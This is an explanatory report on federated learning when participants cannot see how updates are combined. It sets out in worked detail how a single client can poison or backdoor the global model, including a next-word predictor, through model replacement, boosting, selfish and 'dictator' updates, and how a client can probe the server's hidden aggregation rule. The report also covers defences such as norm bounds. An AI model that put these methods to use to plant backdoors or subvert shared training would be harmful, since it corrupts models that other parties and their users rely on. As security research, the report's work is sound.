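# Influence and verification in federated learning when participants cannot see how updates are combined

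## What does a participant see of a federated training round, and what stays hidden?

Federated learning trains one machine-learning model on data that many parties hold, without collecting the data in one place. Each party trains a copy of the model on its own data and sends only the resulting changes to a central server. The server combines these changes, sends out the revised model, and repeats the cycle hundreds or thousands of times. McMahan, Moore and colleagues (2016) introduced the name and the standard method in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data*. They had smartphones in mind, because the photos and typed text on a phone, including passwords, would make good training data but may be too private to copy to a data centre. Google later used the method to train next-word prediction and emoji suggestion for Android, and Apple built its own system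 for Siri and its QuickType keyboard. Hospitals have applied the method to medical records and banks to fraud detection, according to Daly, Xiao and colleagues (2026) in *Toward provably private learning from federated data*.

A participant, which most papers call a "client", is a device or organisation that trains on its own data. It sends the server a vector of changes, called its update, and receives back the shared model, called the global model. A participant usually cannot see the other updates or check that the server followed the rule for combining them (the aggregation rule), and it may not know what that rule is. This report calls this condition opaque aggregation.

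### One round, step by step

Avent, Kairouz and colleagues (2019), in *Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning*, break a typical round into five steps:

1. The server picks participants from those that are eligible. A phone may qualify only while it is idle, charging and on unmetered wi-fi.
2. The chosen participants download the current global model and a training program.
3. Each participant trains the model on its own data, usually by stochastic gradient descent. This method takes a small batch of examples, works out which way to nudge the model's parameters (the numbers that fix its behaviour) to reduce the error, nudges them, and moves on to the next batch.
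4. The server collects the updates and combines them. It may drop slow participants once enough have reported.
5. The server applies the combined change to the global model.

The standard aggregation rule for step 4 is federated averaging, a mean of the updates weighted by how much data each participant holds. In the notation of Bhagoji, Chakraborty and colleagues (2018), in *Analyzing Federated Learning through an Adversarial Lens*, slightly simplified:

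$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \sum_{k} \alpha_k \Delta_k, \qquad \alpha_k = \frac{l_k}{l}$$

Here $G_t$ is the global model at round $t$, $\Delta_k$ is the update from participant $k$, $l_k$ is the number of training examples that participant holds, and $l$ is the total number of examples held by all participants in the round. The weights $\alpha_k$ add up to 1.

Suppose that participants A, B and C train a model with a single parameter, which stands at 2.0. A has 100 examples, B has 300 and C has 600, so their weights are 0.1, 0.3 and 0.6. Training moves the parameter to 2.6 on A's data, to 1.8 on B's and to 2.5 on C's. The updates are therefore +0.6, −0.2 and +0.5, and the combined change is

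$$0.1 \times 0.6 + 0.3 \times (-0.2) + 0.6 \times 0.5 = 0.30$$

The server sends out 2.3 as the new global model. With a million parameters it would do the same sum a million times.

Implementations vary in how they weight the updates. Bagdasaryan, Veit and colleagues (2018), in *How To Backdoor Federated Learning*, ignore the amounts of data and scale a plain sum by a global learning rate $\eta$:

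$$G_{t+1} = G_t + \frac{\eta}{n} \sum_{i=1}^{m} \Delta_i$$

In this version, $n$ is the number of participants in the whole federation, $m$ is the number the server picked for the round, and $\eta$ is a rate that the server sets. If $\eta = n/m$, the average of the participants' models replaces the global model; a smaller $\eta$ moves the global model only part of the way. If the server had picked A, B and C from a federation of 30, the same three updates would have moved the parameter by 0.3 at a rate of 10 and by 0.03 at a rate of 1.

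Averaging the parameters of separately trained neural networks doesn't work in general. McMahan and colleagues trained two digit-recognition models on separate sets of 600 images. When the models started from different random parameters, their average was a bad model. When they started from the same parameters, the average had a clearly lower error on the full training set than either model alone. Step 2 provides that common starting point in every round, so every participant, honest or not, holds a full copy of the current model.

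### Many devices or a few organisations

Avent and colleagues distinguish two settings. In cross-device learning, the participants are very large numbers of phones or other devices. In cross-silo learning, they are a handful of organisations, such as hospitals or banks, each with its own data. The figures below are the rough sizes they gave in 2019.

| | Cross-device | Cross-silo |
|---|---|---|
| Participants | a population of a million to ten billion devices | typically 2 to 100 organisations |
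| Taking part in one round | 50 to 5,000 | most or all |
| How often one participant takes part | probably once per model | potentially every round |
| Reliability | 5% or more drop out of a round | almost always available |
| Can the server address a participant by name? | no | yes |

A participant's influence depends heavily on whether training is cross-device or cross-silo. One phone among 1,000 with equal amounts of data has a weight of 0.001, in a single round out of perhaps several thousand. One hospital among ten has a weight of 0.1 in every round, and can see how the model changes before sending its next update. Avent and colleagues note that an attacker who controls one participant may be insignificant in the cross-device setting but have an enormous impact in the cross-silo setting.

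The best-known production systems are cross-device and run by large technology companies. There are fewer cross-silo projects than the volume of research would suggest. Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on such projects and found that adoption remains limited and that trust between the organisations is among the recurring obstacles. Some interviewees dealt with this through a central coordinator or legal contracts. A hospital in such a project may therefore know exactly who the other members are, and have a contract with them, but still be unable to see what they send.

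In both settings, participants' data differ in kind as well as in amount. Avent and colleagues describe several such differences. The inputs may differ, as when two people write the same word with a different slant and stroke width. The mix of labels may differ, since kangaroos are found only in Australia or in zoos. The same label may apply to things that look different, such as parked cars that are covered in snow in some places but not in others. The same input may also have different correct answers, because people finish the same sentence differently. Such data are called non-IID, meaning that the participants' examples are not independent draws from one common distribution.

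It is hard for a server to spot dishonest participants by looking for unusual updates. Bagdasaryan and colleagues point out that models trained on small, dissimilar datasets overfit and end up with considerably different parameters, even when every participant is honest. An unusual update may come from an attacker or from the one hospital that treats a rare disease.

### Three kinds of opacity

At the end of the round above, A knows the 2.0 it received, the +0.6 it sent, and the 2.3 that came back. In general, a participant can inspect whatever the server sends it in the rounds it joins. A phone may receive only one intermediate model during training, while a hospital may receive all of them. People outside the training process see even less. Engineers and analysts get whichever models the operator releases to them, and the public gets the final model, sometimes only through a service that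 returns predictions.

A cannot work out the other updates from its three numbers. Even if A knew the weights, it could work out only that 0.3 times B's update plus 0.6 times C's update equals 0.24, and infinitely many pairs of updates satisfy that. Updates are hidden for privacy, because they can reveal the data behind them. McMahan and colleagues note that for a simple model that counts words, the non-zero entries of an update reveal exactly which words someone typed. Participants therefore cannot see one another's updates unless some of them collude and share theirs. In the basic scheme the server sees each update, but many systems prevent this with secure aggregation, a cryptographic protocol that shows the server only the sum.

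The aggregation rule is just as hard to infer from the result. The plain mean of +0.6, −0.2 and +0.5 is 0.3, the same as the weighted mean, so A could not tell which of the two the server used. A median would have produced 2.5 from these updates, but A could not rule it out without seeing the other updates, because it would have produced 2.3 if B had sent −0.1 and C +0.3. The server knows its own rule and weights, but how much participants and outsiders know about them depends on the operator. *Local Model Poisoning Attacks to Byzantine-Robust Federated Learning* (Fang, Cao and colleagues, 2019) considers both attackers who know the rule and attackers who don't, and notes that a provider may publish the rule to win trust.

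There are two common reasons not to publish how updates are combined. The first is commercial. Daly, Eichner and colleagues (2024) report in *Federated Learning in Practice* that some production systems remain closed source and proprietary. The second is defence against attackers, who can adjust their next attempt if they learn which suspicious updates the server rejected. To address this, Lesaignoux, Mármol Campos and colleagues (2026), in *End-to-End Verifiable and Robust Federated Learning*, publish the rule but conceal its decisions, including the number of participants it excluded.

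Participants also cannot see whether the server combined the updates correctly. The server could have discarded all three updates and added 0.3 anyway, and A would have received the same 2.3. Lesaignoux and colleagues note that a dishonest server might leave out some updates, change their weights, replace them, tamper with intermediate results, or return a model unrelated to what it received. Neither participants nor outsiders can rule any of this out. In Google's earlier system, as the 2026 paper by Daly and colleagues describes it, a device owner could with substantial effort inspect the software on the phone, but could not verify what ran on the server.

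This third kind of opacity arises without anyone intending it, because the computation runs on someone else's machine. Privacy makes it worse, because participants don't have the inputs they would need to check the sum by repeating it. McMahan and colleagues conceded at the outset that participants must place some trust in the server. Auditors and regulators have the same difficulty. In *SoK*, a survey of methods for verifying federated learning, Rizzini, Esposito and colleagues argue that an organisation subject to the EU's AI Act and data protection law has to show that training followed its declared policies, and that keeping the data local doesn't show this. Testing the finished model isn't enough either. They cite a theoretical result that whoever trains a model can plant behaviour in it that no efficient test will detect.

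An operator can reveal one part of a training round while keeping others hidden. Publishing the server's source code shows participants the rule for combining updates, but they still cannot tell whether the server runs that code. In the design by Lesaignoux and colleagues, anyone can verify the execution, but only the server can see the updates.

The classic round also no longer describes every deployment. In the system Google now uses for Gboard, its Android keyboard, phones upload encrypted training data instead of computing updates. All training happens on servers inside trusted execution environments, which are protected areas of a processor that isolate a program from the machine's operator. Google made the change partly so that outsiders could check what the server does with the data.

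### Dishonest participants and dishonest servers

The server sees neither a participant's data nor its training, so it cannot check how an update was produced. Exploiting this is generally called poisoning, and the literature classifies poisoning attacks by aim and by method.

Untargeted poisoning tries to make the global model perform badly overall. Fang and colleagues give the example of a company that sabotages a competitor's system until the model is useless. A backdoor changes the model's behavior only on inputs the attacker has chosen. In an example from Bagdasaryan and colleagues, an image classifier labels every car with a racing stripe as a bird and classifies everything else correctly. Backdoors are harder to notice because the usual check on a model is its overall accuracy.

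In data poisoning, an attacker corrupts the training data, for instance by swapping labels, and then trains as the protocol prescribes. In model poisoning, the attacker crafts the update directly, without having to train honestly or at all. Model poisoning can achieve anything data poisoning can, because the attacker can always send the update that the corrupted data would have produced. Data poisoning requires less access, though, and is the only option for someone who can influence what a phone records but cannot alter its software.

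None of this requires seeing how the server combines updates. The attacker that Bhagoji and colleagues study controls a single participant, has no accomplices and cannot see anyone else's update. Bagdasaryan and colleagues give their attacker full control of one or a few participants (their data, training procedure and submitted updates) but no control over how the server combines updates.

A defense against dishonest participants may not protect against a dishonest server, and vice versa. Aggregation rules that resist outlying updates protect the global model from bad participants only if the server applies them faithfully. A proof that the server added up the updates correctly doesn't protect against a bad participant, because a correct sum can include a poisoned update. The two kinds of defense can also conflict. Secure aggregation protects participants by hiding their individual updates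 from the server, but this also prevents an honest server from finding out which participant sent a poisoned update.

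## How far can one participant move the model when updates are averaged?

If the server takes a plain or weighted average and does not limit the size of an update, one participant can move the global model to any point it likes in a single round. Blanchard, El Mhamdi and colleagues (2017), in *Byzantine-Tolerant Machine Learning*, proved this for every aggregation rule that multiplies each update by a fixed non-zero weight and adds up the results. Suppose participant $i$ has weight $\lambda_i$, and the last of the $n$ participants wants the combined change to be $U$. It sends

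$$\Delta_n = \frac{1}{\lambda_n}\left(U - \sum_{i=1}^{n-1} \lambda_i \Delta_i\right)$$

The server multiplies this by $\lambda_n$ and adds the other contributions, which cancel, leaving $U$.

Participant A from the earlier example has a weight of 0.1. The model stands at 2.0, and B and C together contribute +0.24. To move the model to 3.0, A needs a combined change of 1.0, so it sends (1.0 − 0.24) / 0.1 = 7.6. The server multiplies this by A's weight to get 0.76 and adds the 0.24 from B and C, which moves the model by 1.0 to 3.0.

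The proof assumes that the attacker knows the other updates. Under opaque aggregation, A doesn't know that B and C contribute 0.24. If A ignores their contribution and sends 1.0 / 0.1 = 10, the model ends up at 3.24, which misses A's target by 0.24. Hiding the other updates therefore makes A's attack less accurate but doesn't limit how far A can move the model. A can reduce the error by waiting until the others' contributions are small, or by working out what they contributed in earlier rounds.

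### Model replacement

Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that the obvious way to plant a backdoor, training on examples of it and sending the resulting update, hardly works with federated averaging. The other updates cancel out most of the attacker's contribution, and the rest soon disappears from the global model. The researchers used this attack as a baseline for model replacement, in which the attacker tries to substitute a complete model of their choosing for the global model.

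Recall that their server multiplies the sum of the $m$ updates in a round by $\eta/n$, its learning rate divided by the size of the whole federation. The attacker, as participant $m$, wants the next global model to be $X$, a model that does the ordinary task well and also contains the backdoor. Setting $G_{t+1} = X$ and solving for the attacker's update gives

$$\Delta_m = \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G_t) - \sum_{i=1}^{m-1} \Delta_i \approx \frac{n}{\eta}(X - G_t)$$

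The approximation drops the sum of the honest updates, which the attacker can't see. Bagdasaryan and colleagues justify this by arguing that the honest updates mostly cancel later in training. In early rounds, the model learns patterns common to every participant's data, such as frequent words or simple shapes, so the honest updates point in similar directions and add up to a large change. Once the model has learned these patterns, each update fits it to the quirks of one participant's data, so the updates point in different directions.

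The factor $n/\eta$ undoes the server's scaling, so the attacker's update arrives at its intended size. Suppose a model has one parameter, which stands at 0.50, the attacker wants 0.80, and $n/\eta$ is 100. If the attacker trained a model with the value 0.80 and submitted it unscaled, its update of 0.30 would shrink to 0.003 and the global model would move to 0.503. Instead it submits a model with the value

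$$100 \times (0.80 - 0.50) + 0.50 = 30.5$$

which amounts to an update of 30.0. The server divides that by 100, adds 0.30 to the old value and gets 0.80.

This assumes that the honest updates cancel completely. If they add up to +0.5, the new value is 0.805. In general, the new model equals $X$ plus the step the honest participants would have caused anyway. That step is small late in training, but early on it is large and can overwrite the parameters that hold the backdoor.

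The factor, $n/\eta$, depends on the server's settings. With $\eta = n/m$, it equals the number of participants in the round, so it is 10 for a group of ten hospitals with equal weights and 1,000 for a round with 1,000 phones. An attacker who doesn't know the factor can find a workable value by trial and error. The value need not be exact. Bagdasaryan and colleagues still got high backdoor accuracy with factors below $n/\eta$, and larger factors did not ruin the model's ordinary accuracy.

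### The experiments of 2018

Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested model replacement on two tasks. The first was image classification on CIFAR-10, a standard collection of small photographs in ten classes. They divided its 50,000 training images unevenly among 100 participants, and the server picked 10 participants at random in each round. The attacker wanted the model to label certain cars as birds: green cars, cars with racing stripes, or cars in front of a striped wall. Only the attacker had such pictures, between 12 and 30 of each kind.

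The second task was next-word prediction, with 83,293 Reddit users as participants and 100 of them in each round. The attacker wanted the model to complete a particular sentence with a chosen word, for example "pasta from Astoria is" with "delicious". The scaling factor was about 100 in both tasks.

In the simplest test, the attacker controlled one participant, which took part in one round. Accuracy on the backdoor immediately rose to almost 100%, while accuracy on the main task did not fall. Data poisoning under the same conditions failed to plant the backdoor. A single update could also plant ten word-prediction backdoors. The global model reached at least 90% accuracy on each, and its accuracy on the main task fell by less than one percentage point.

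The backdoors faded as honest participants kept training. The striped-wall backdoor outlasted the green-car one, perhaps because green cars look more like the honest participants' pictures. Even a weak word-prediction backdoor lasted more than 20 rounds. In a run of 10,000 rounds, backdoors planted in the very early rounds soon faded, but those planted after round 1,000 tended to last a long time.

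An attacker who controls more participants gets more chances to take part and renew the backdoor. On CIFAR-10, model replacement with 1% of the participants did as well as data poisoning with 20%. In the often-quoted Reddit comparison, with about 80,000 participants, model replacement needed 8 compromised participants to reach 50% backdoor accuracy. The paper's figures for data poisoning are inconsistent. Its introduction gives 400 participants, but its results section gives 2.5%, which would be about 2,000. Model replacement therefore needed either 50 or 250 times fewer participants, depending on which figure is correct.

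The 50% is an average over 100 rounds. With 8 attackers among 83,293 participants, a server that selects 100 participants per round would pick an attacker about once in those 100 rounds. One successful round was evidently enough to keep the backdoor in the model for much of the run.

These results show that the arithmetic works on real neural networks, but they are weaker evidence about how well a backdoor generalises. The CIFAR-10 figures come from 1,000 rotated and cropped versions of just three held-out pictures, and no honest participant had pictures with the backdoor feature. Bagdasaryan and colleagues found that when honest participants hold similar pictures, the attack still succeeds but the backdoor fades faster.

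Researchers still disagree about how seriously to take the attack. *CARVY-FL* (2026), which proposes a defence based on voting, treats a backdoor planted by model replacement as the primary threat because it harms ordinary performance so little that it is hard to notice. *Mitigating Backdoor Attacks in Federated Learning Using PPA and MiniMax Game Theory* (2026) says model replacement can be highly effective but is less realistic in practice because it requires a more powerful attacker. Model replacement remains a standard test case, and *Unveiling the Security Risks of Federated Learning in the Wild* (2026) includes it among six backdoor attacks in a benchmark where attackers make up 1% to 10% of the participants.

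### A single participant who attacks repeatedly

Bhagoji and colleagues independently arrived at nearly the same arithmetic. In a method they call boosting, their attacker multiplies its update by $1/\alpha_m$, the inverse of its weight in the average. The attacker controls one participant out of either 10 or 100, and in the larger group the server picks a tenth of the participants each round. All participants have similar data, which makes an odd update easier to spot.

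The attacker wanted the model to classify one particular picture of a sandal as a sneaker. The picture came from Fashion-MNIST, which has 60,000 training images of clothing and footwear. With 10 participants and a boost of 10, the global model assigned "sneaker" a probability of 0.63 in round 2, 0.93 in round 3 and 0.99 in round 4. It still learned to classify the other pictures well. The attack also worked on a model that predicts from census records whether someone earns more than $50,000 a year.

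Data poisoning also failed when Bhagoji and colleagues added 1,000 mislabelled copies of the sandal to the attacker's training data, and the global model still classified the sandal correctly. Boosting the resulting update did not help, because it also magnified everything else the attacker's model had learned, which damaged the global model. An attacker does better by computing the harmful part of the update separately and boosting only that part.

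A server that checked could easily recognise the boosted updates. When Bhagoji and colleagues applied the attacker's update to the global model on its own, accuracy on test data was far below normal, and the update's distances from the others also set it apart. They then had the attacker train its update to resemble honest updates as well as to produce the wrong answer. This largely defeated both checks but slowed the attack. The probability of the wrong answer was only 0.34 in round 3 and reached 0.88 in round 4.

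The two research groups criticised each other's attacks. Bhagoji and colleagues argued that model replacement is ineffective before the model has converged. Bagdasaryan and colleagues replied that boosting changes the answer for only one picture and requires the attacker to take part in every round, because the model otherwise forgets what it was taught. The experiments give some support to both objections, so the attacks suit different settings. A phone that takes part once has to rely on a single replacement late in training, while a hospital that always takes part can start boosting early and continue in every round.

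### Estimating what the others will send

A participant in consecutive rounds can also improve its aim by estimating what the others contribute, which it can't see directly. It knows the last two global models and its own last update. Subtracting its own contribution from the change in the model leaves everyone else's combined contribution. A could find the 0.24 this way after the round if it knew its weight. *Achieving Security and Privacy in Federated Learning Systems* (2020) points out that this is also a fairly good guess at what the others will contribute next, because honest updates change little from one round to the next as the model converges.

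Bhagoji and colleagues tried two ways of using such a guess. In the first, the attacker started training from where it expected the others' updates to move the model. This raised the probability of the wrong answer in round 2 from 0.63 to 0.82. In the second, the attacker tried to cancel the others' expected contribution by subtracting it from its own update. This made the attack less successful and interfered with the training of the global model. The interference is unsurprising, since cancelling the honest participants' updates removes what the model learns from them. This attacker needs those updates to keep the model useful.

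Cancelling makes more sense for a participant that wants the model to fit its own data and cares less about everyone else's. Augello, Gupta and colleagues (2024), in *Tackling Selfish Clients in Federated Learning*, call such participants selfish. Let $k$ be the number of participants, $\delta_s$ the update that honest training would produce on the selfish participant's data, and $\bar\delta$ its estimate of the average update from the others. It sends

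$$\hat\delta_s = \alpha k(\delta_s - \bar\delta) + \bar\delta$$

If the estimate is right, the server's average is $\alpha\delta_s + (1-\alpha)\bar\delta$, so the participant has in effect chosen its own weight, $\alpha$. An honest participant has $\alpha = 1/k$. In a group of 50, a selfish participant with $\alpha = 0.3$ counts as much as 15 honest ones, and one with $\alpha = 1$ replaces the whole combined change with its own.

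Augello and colleagues tested this with 50 participants, each holding two of the ten classes in CIFAR-10. As $\alpha$ rose, a single selfish participant got better accuracy on its own data and the others did worse. The paper reports that one such participant could reduce accuracy by up to 36%. Its estimate of the others' average update did not have to be very accurate. In a variant where it also had to work out $k$, the estimate was typically about 28 degrees off the true direction on CIFAR-10 and 23 degrees off on MNIST, a set of handwritten digits.

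### A participant that erases everyone else

The extreme case is a *dictator client*, a participant that removes all other contributions from the global model every round and keeps only its own. It undoes what the others sent in the previous round, rather than guessing what they are about to send, as the selfish method does. It can calculate what to undo exactly if it knows how the server combines the updates.

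The method assumes that the server simply adds the updates, and that an honest participant takes one gradient step on its data per round. The dictator keeps a private model $P_t$, which starts out identical to the global model and which it trains only on its own data. Let $d(P_t)$ be the change that one training step makes to the private model, so that $P_{t+1} = P_t + d(P_t)$. In the first round the dictator behaves honestly. From then on it sends

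$$\Delta_{\text{dict}} = d(P_t) - (G_t - P_t)$$

The first term is the dictator's own next step. The bracket is the gap between the global model and the private one, which consists of the other participants' contributions from the previous round. The server adds this update and the honest ones to $G_t$ and gets

$$G_{t+1} = P_{t+1} + \sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_i$$

The new global model is the dictator's private model plus one round of honest updates, which the dictator will remove in the next round.

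For example, suppose that after many rounds the private model stands at 3.00 and the global model at 2.95, because the others' last updates added up to −0.05. The dictator's next training step takes its private model to 3.01. It sends +0.06, which is +0.01 for its own step plus +0.05 to cancel the others' last updates. If the others' updates add up to −0.05 again, the global model becomes 2.96, which is still 0.05 below the private model. The global model therefore keeps only the honest participants' latest updates, however many rounds they train.

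The formula also reduces to $\Delta_{\text{dict}} = P_{t+1} - G_t$, the difference between the model the dictator wants and the model it has. This is model replacement with a scaling factor of 1, repeated every round, with the dictator's privately trained model as the target. If the server averaged the updates instead of adding them, the dictator would have to multiply its update by the number of participants, as in model replacement. It also needs to know the server's learning rate, which it can estimate from the server's response to an oversized update.

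Tests on MNIST and CIFAR-10 used five participants, each with examples from only two of the ten classes. The table gives the global model's accuracy on each participant's own data, first when everyone was honest and then when that participant was the dictator.

| Participant | MNIST, all honest | MNIST, as dictator | CIFAR-10, all honest | CIFAR-10, as dictator |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 96.2% | 99.6% | 39.0% | 73.7% |
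| 2 | 79.3% | 93.9% | 12.5% | 65.2% |
| 3 | 66.8% | 97.4% | 31.1% | 66.5% |
| 4 | 88.1% | 98.9% | 23.7% | 74.0% |
| 5 | 66.4% | 94.4% | 52.6% | 77.1% |

In every dictator run, the global model scored 0% on the data of all four other participants.

The zeros confirm that the method erased the other participants' contributions, but they are weak evidence of how much harm it would do where participants' data overlap. A model that has seen only the digits 0 and 1 never predicts 7, so it gets every 7 wrong. Training on one participant's data alone would produce the same zeros without any attack. If five hospitals all treated the same common diseases, a model trained at one of them would still work to some extent at the others.

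The dictator's gains on its own data should be read with the same caution. A model that only has to tell two classes apart can score 50% by guessing, while an honest global model has to choose among ten. The clearest example is a further test on news articles, in which four participants each held articles from a single category. Three of them reached 100% accuracy on their own data as dictators, but a model that assigns every article to that participant's category would score the same.

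Augello and colleagues point out that full replacement also leaves a dictator with the model it could have trained alone, so it has no reason to join. That is why they let their selfish participants choose a smaller $\alpha$. A dictator needs some other motive, such as imposing its model on everyone else or collecting a larger reward in a scheme that pays participants according to how much they appear to contribute.

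### Several dictators at once

Dictators can cooperate by sharing their training steps and building a joint private model. Each then removes an equal share of the honest contributions. When participants 2 and 3 did this on MNIST, the global model scored about 88% on each one's data and 0% on everyone else's. On CIFAR-10, it scored 35% and 43% on their data, and results varied widely between runs. Three cooperating dictators also completely shut out the other two participants.

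One participant can replace the joint model with its own in a single update. To do this, it secretly keeps a second, private model that contains only its own training, tracks the accumulated difference between the two models, and sends that difference as its update. In a test with two participants, one did this in round 10, and the joint model abruptly lost its accuracy on the other's data.

Dictators that don't cooperate ruin the model for everyone. Suppose all five participants follow the method independently. Each first-round contribution is added to the model once, and the other four participants each subtract it in the second round. This leaves −3 times the original contribution, so the model moves away from what it had learned. With $N$ participants, the multiple is $-(N-2)$. In a test of this case, the model's error rose rapidly on every participant's data.

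Selfish participants interfere with each other in the same way even in a larger group, so one participant's control over the average depends on nobody else trying the same thing. In the CIFAR-10 experiments by Augello and colleagues, two selfish participants out of 50 both benefited as long as $\alpha$ was no more than 0.3. Above that, each tried to cancel the other's oversized updates, and from about 0.4 training began to break down. With three or more selfish participants and no defence, the model did not converge.

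### Missed rounds and capped updates

The dictator method assumes that everyone takes part in every round. A further test instead dropped one of the five participants at random in each round. On MNIST, the dictators still scored between 90% and 99.6% on their own data and 0% on the rest. Dropping two participants made training noisier but did not stop the attack. Judging by the formula, this is probably because the dictator sends the whole gap between its private model and the current global model, so it can remove contributions that have built up over several rounds.

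A participant in a group of five that misses an occasional round still takes part far more often than a phone in the cross-device setting, which may take part only once. The phone can replace the model in that round, but it can't remove what honest participants add afterwards. Sustained dictatorship is therefore mainly a danger in cross-silo learning. Even there, the model always includes the honest participants' latest updates, which have a larger effect if each participant trains for many steps per round, as in standard federated averaging, instead of just one.

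All of these methods depend on large updates. Model replacement multiplies the update by 100 or more in a large federation. A dictator among five has to outweigh four others and also take its own step. More generally, Augello and colleagues proved that if a selfish participant's honest update would be about as long as the others' average, any update that gives it extra influence must be longer than its honest one.

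The server can therefore weaken such attacks by setting a norm bound, a maximum length to which it shrinks any longer update. In the five-participant tests, this stopped a single dictator but worked less well against groups. With two cooperating dictators on MNIST, the bound lowered the model's accuracy on the dictators' data from about 88% to 65% and 51%, but accuracy on the honest participants' data was still only 0.4%, 10.6% and 0%. On CIFAR-10, two dictators lost their dominance, and the model scored slightly higher on one honest participant's data, at 24.7%, than on either dictator's. Three dictators out of five stayed in control on both datasets. They formed a majority, so their combined updates could outweigh the honest ones even when each was within the bound.

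## What can a participant learn about the hidden aggregation from the models it gets back?

A participant that receives two global models in a row knows the exact change the server made in between. If the server uses federated averaging and the participant knows its own weight, it can subtract its own share to get the combined contribution of everyone else. For participant A:

$$\sum_{k \neq A} \alpha_k \Delta_k = (G_{t+1} - G_t) - \alpha_A \Delta_A$$

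In the earlier example, this is 0.30 − 0.06 = 0.24. The subtraction works separately for each parameter, so it is no harder with a large model.

The sum reveals more about individual updates when the group is smaller. In a federation of two, it contains only one other update, so each participant learns the other's update up to a scaling factor. With ten participants, each learns only the sum of the other nine updates. Secure aggregation doesn't prevent this, because it hides the individual updates but not their total, which the global model still reflects.

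If a participant is wrong about its own weight, it will miscalculate the sum of the others' contributions. If A assumed that all three participants counted equally, it would subtract 0.20 instead of 0.06 and conclude that B and C had contributed 0.10 instead of 0.24. The error equals A's update multiplied by the error in its weight. A could get the correct sum without knowing its weight by sending an update of zero, but it would then contribute nothing to the model that round.

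### Measuring the server's scale

A participant that doesn't know how strongly the server scales its updates can measure it. Alipour and Mohammadi Amiri (2025), in *Power to the Clients*, describe a way to do this in one round for a server that adds up the updates and multiplies the total by a learning rate $\eta$. The participant sends a very large number $B$ as its update and divides the resulting change in the model by $B$:

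$$\hat\eta = \frac{G_{t+1} - G_t}{B} = \eta + \frac{\eta \sum_{\text{others}} \Delta_i}{B} \approx \eta$$

Suppose the learning rate is 0.1 and the other updates add up to 2. If the participant sends 10, the model moves by 1.2 and the estimate is 0.12, which is 20% too high. If it sends 1,000, the model moves by 100.2 and the estimate is 0.1002.

The large update spoils the model for a round, although the participant can then use its estimate to undo the damage. The server can also easily notice the update, as can any participant that compares successive models. A norm bound would defeat the method. If the server shrank the update from 1,000 to 5, the model would move by 0.7 and the participant would estimate the learning rate as 0.0007.

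The measurement gives only the overall effect of the participant's update, not the number of participants or the learning rate that determined it. In the experiments by Bagdasaryan and colleagues, the image-classification server had 100 participants and a learning rate of 1, and the word-prediction server had 83,293 participants and a learning rate of 800. Both divided each update by about 100, so a participant could not have told from this number that one federation was more than 800 times as large as the other.

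Bagdasaryan and colleagues suggest a slower method for an attacker trying to plant a backdoor. The attacker multiplies its update by a larger factor each round and tests how well the returned model has learned the backdoor. The method takes several rounds, so it doesn't suit a phone that the server picks only once. It also may not reveal the true factor, because smaller factors can work too.

### When different rules give the same model

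These calculations assume that the server sums or averages the updates, which a participant often can't confirm from a single returned model. Suppose a participant in a group of three sends 9 and sees the model move by 2. The server may have taken the median of 1, 2 and 9 or the mean of 1, −4 and 9, since both equal 2.

A plain mean can always explain the result of a single round. Here, the other two updates would only have to add up to −3. The participant can still judge which explanation is more plausible. If honest updates in this project usually lie between 0 and 3, a −4 would be odd, and the median would be the better guess. That judgment is less reliable when participants' data differ widely, because honest updates then differ widely too.

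Some aggregation rules are identical for a particular group size. *Robust and Personalized Federated Learning for Aircraft-Engine Prognostics* (2026) compares several rules for four participants that train a model to predict when simulated jet engines will fail. Two of the rules are the median and the trimmed mean, which discards the highest and lowest values of each parameter and averages the rest. With four participants, both give the average of the middle two values, so no participant could tell them apart. With six participants, which the study also tries, a trimmed mean that discards one value at each end averages four values, while the median still averages the middle two.

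### What repeated rounds add

A participant learns more if it can send different updates and compare the results. The table gives another example, in which the other two participants always send 1 and 2, and the server uses a plain mean, a median, or a mean with a norm bound of 3.

| Update sent | Change under a plain mean | Change under a median | Change under a mean with a norm bound of 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
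| 3 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 9 | 4 | 2 | 2 |
| −9 | −2 | 1 | 0 |

A participant that sends 3 learns nothing about the rule. Sending 9 distinguishes the plain mean from the other two, because only the plain mean keeps changing as the update grows. Sending −9 distinguishes all three. Even then, the participant has ruled out only the other rules on its list, and a rule it hadn't considered could produce the same three results.

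In real training, the other updates change every round, so the participant can't repeat the experiment under the same conditions. It has to separate its own effect from everyone else's, which is easier late in training, when honest updates change little between rounds. A very large update also stands out against the others, but a bounded response to it wouldn't show whether the server used a median, capped the update's length, discarded the update, or did something else.

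Repeated rounds can also reveal more about the other participants, especially if the group changes. Suppose C misses a round. The group then holds 400 examples instead of 1,000, so A's weight rises from 0.1 to 0.25 and B's from 0.3 to 0.75. If A knows who took part and how much data each has, it can subtract a quarter of its own update from the change in the model, divide the rest by 0.75, and get B's update exactly.

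A participant can learn about others without tampering with its updates. *Client-specific Property Inference against Secure Aggregation in Federated Learning* (2023) shows that a passive observer who follows the protocol and sees only the global model in each round can learn facts about a particular participant, such as whether that participant's training data include certain examples. The attack works even with secure aggregation.

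### Partial participation, noise and server-side optimisers

The reconstruction is exact only if the participant sees the model immediately before and after a round and knows how the server turned the updates into a change. A phone that takes part twice, hundreds of rounds apart, can compute only the total change over that period, not how much of it came from any particular round. It may also lack information about how many others took part.

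Noise makes the reconstruction inexact. Bagdasaryan and colleagues tested a privacy protection in which the server caps the length of each update and adds random noise to every parameter of the average. The server tells all participants the cap, so they know at least one part of the rule. A participant that subtracts its own contribution is left with the sum of the other updates plus the noise.

The noise hides single parameters much better than it hides an update as a whole. Suppose there are 1,000 equally weighted participants, the cap is 15 and the noise has a standard deviation of 0.01, with the cap and noise both among the values tested. If one participant spreads an update of length 15 evenly over the 10 million parameters of the word-prediction model, it changes each parameter of the average by about 0.000005, some 2,000 times less than the noise. But the participant can measure how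 far the whole model moved in the direction of its update. Most of the noise cancels out across the parameters in this measurement, leaving noise of about 0.01 compared with the participant's own contribution of 0.015. The other 999 updates also affect the measurement, so the participant would probably still learn little from a single round.

Some servers also process the combined change before applying it. With momentum, for example, the server adds a fraction of the previous round's movement to the new change. Suppose this fraction is 0.9, the model moved by 0.5 in the previous round, and the new updates average 0.30. The model then moves by 0.45 + 0.30 = 0.75. If A assumed plain averaging, it would attribute 0.69 to B and C instead of 0.24. If A knew about the momentum and had kept the last three global models, it could subtract the 0.45 and get the correct 0.24.

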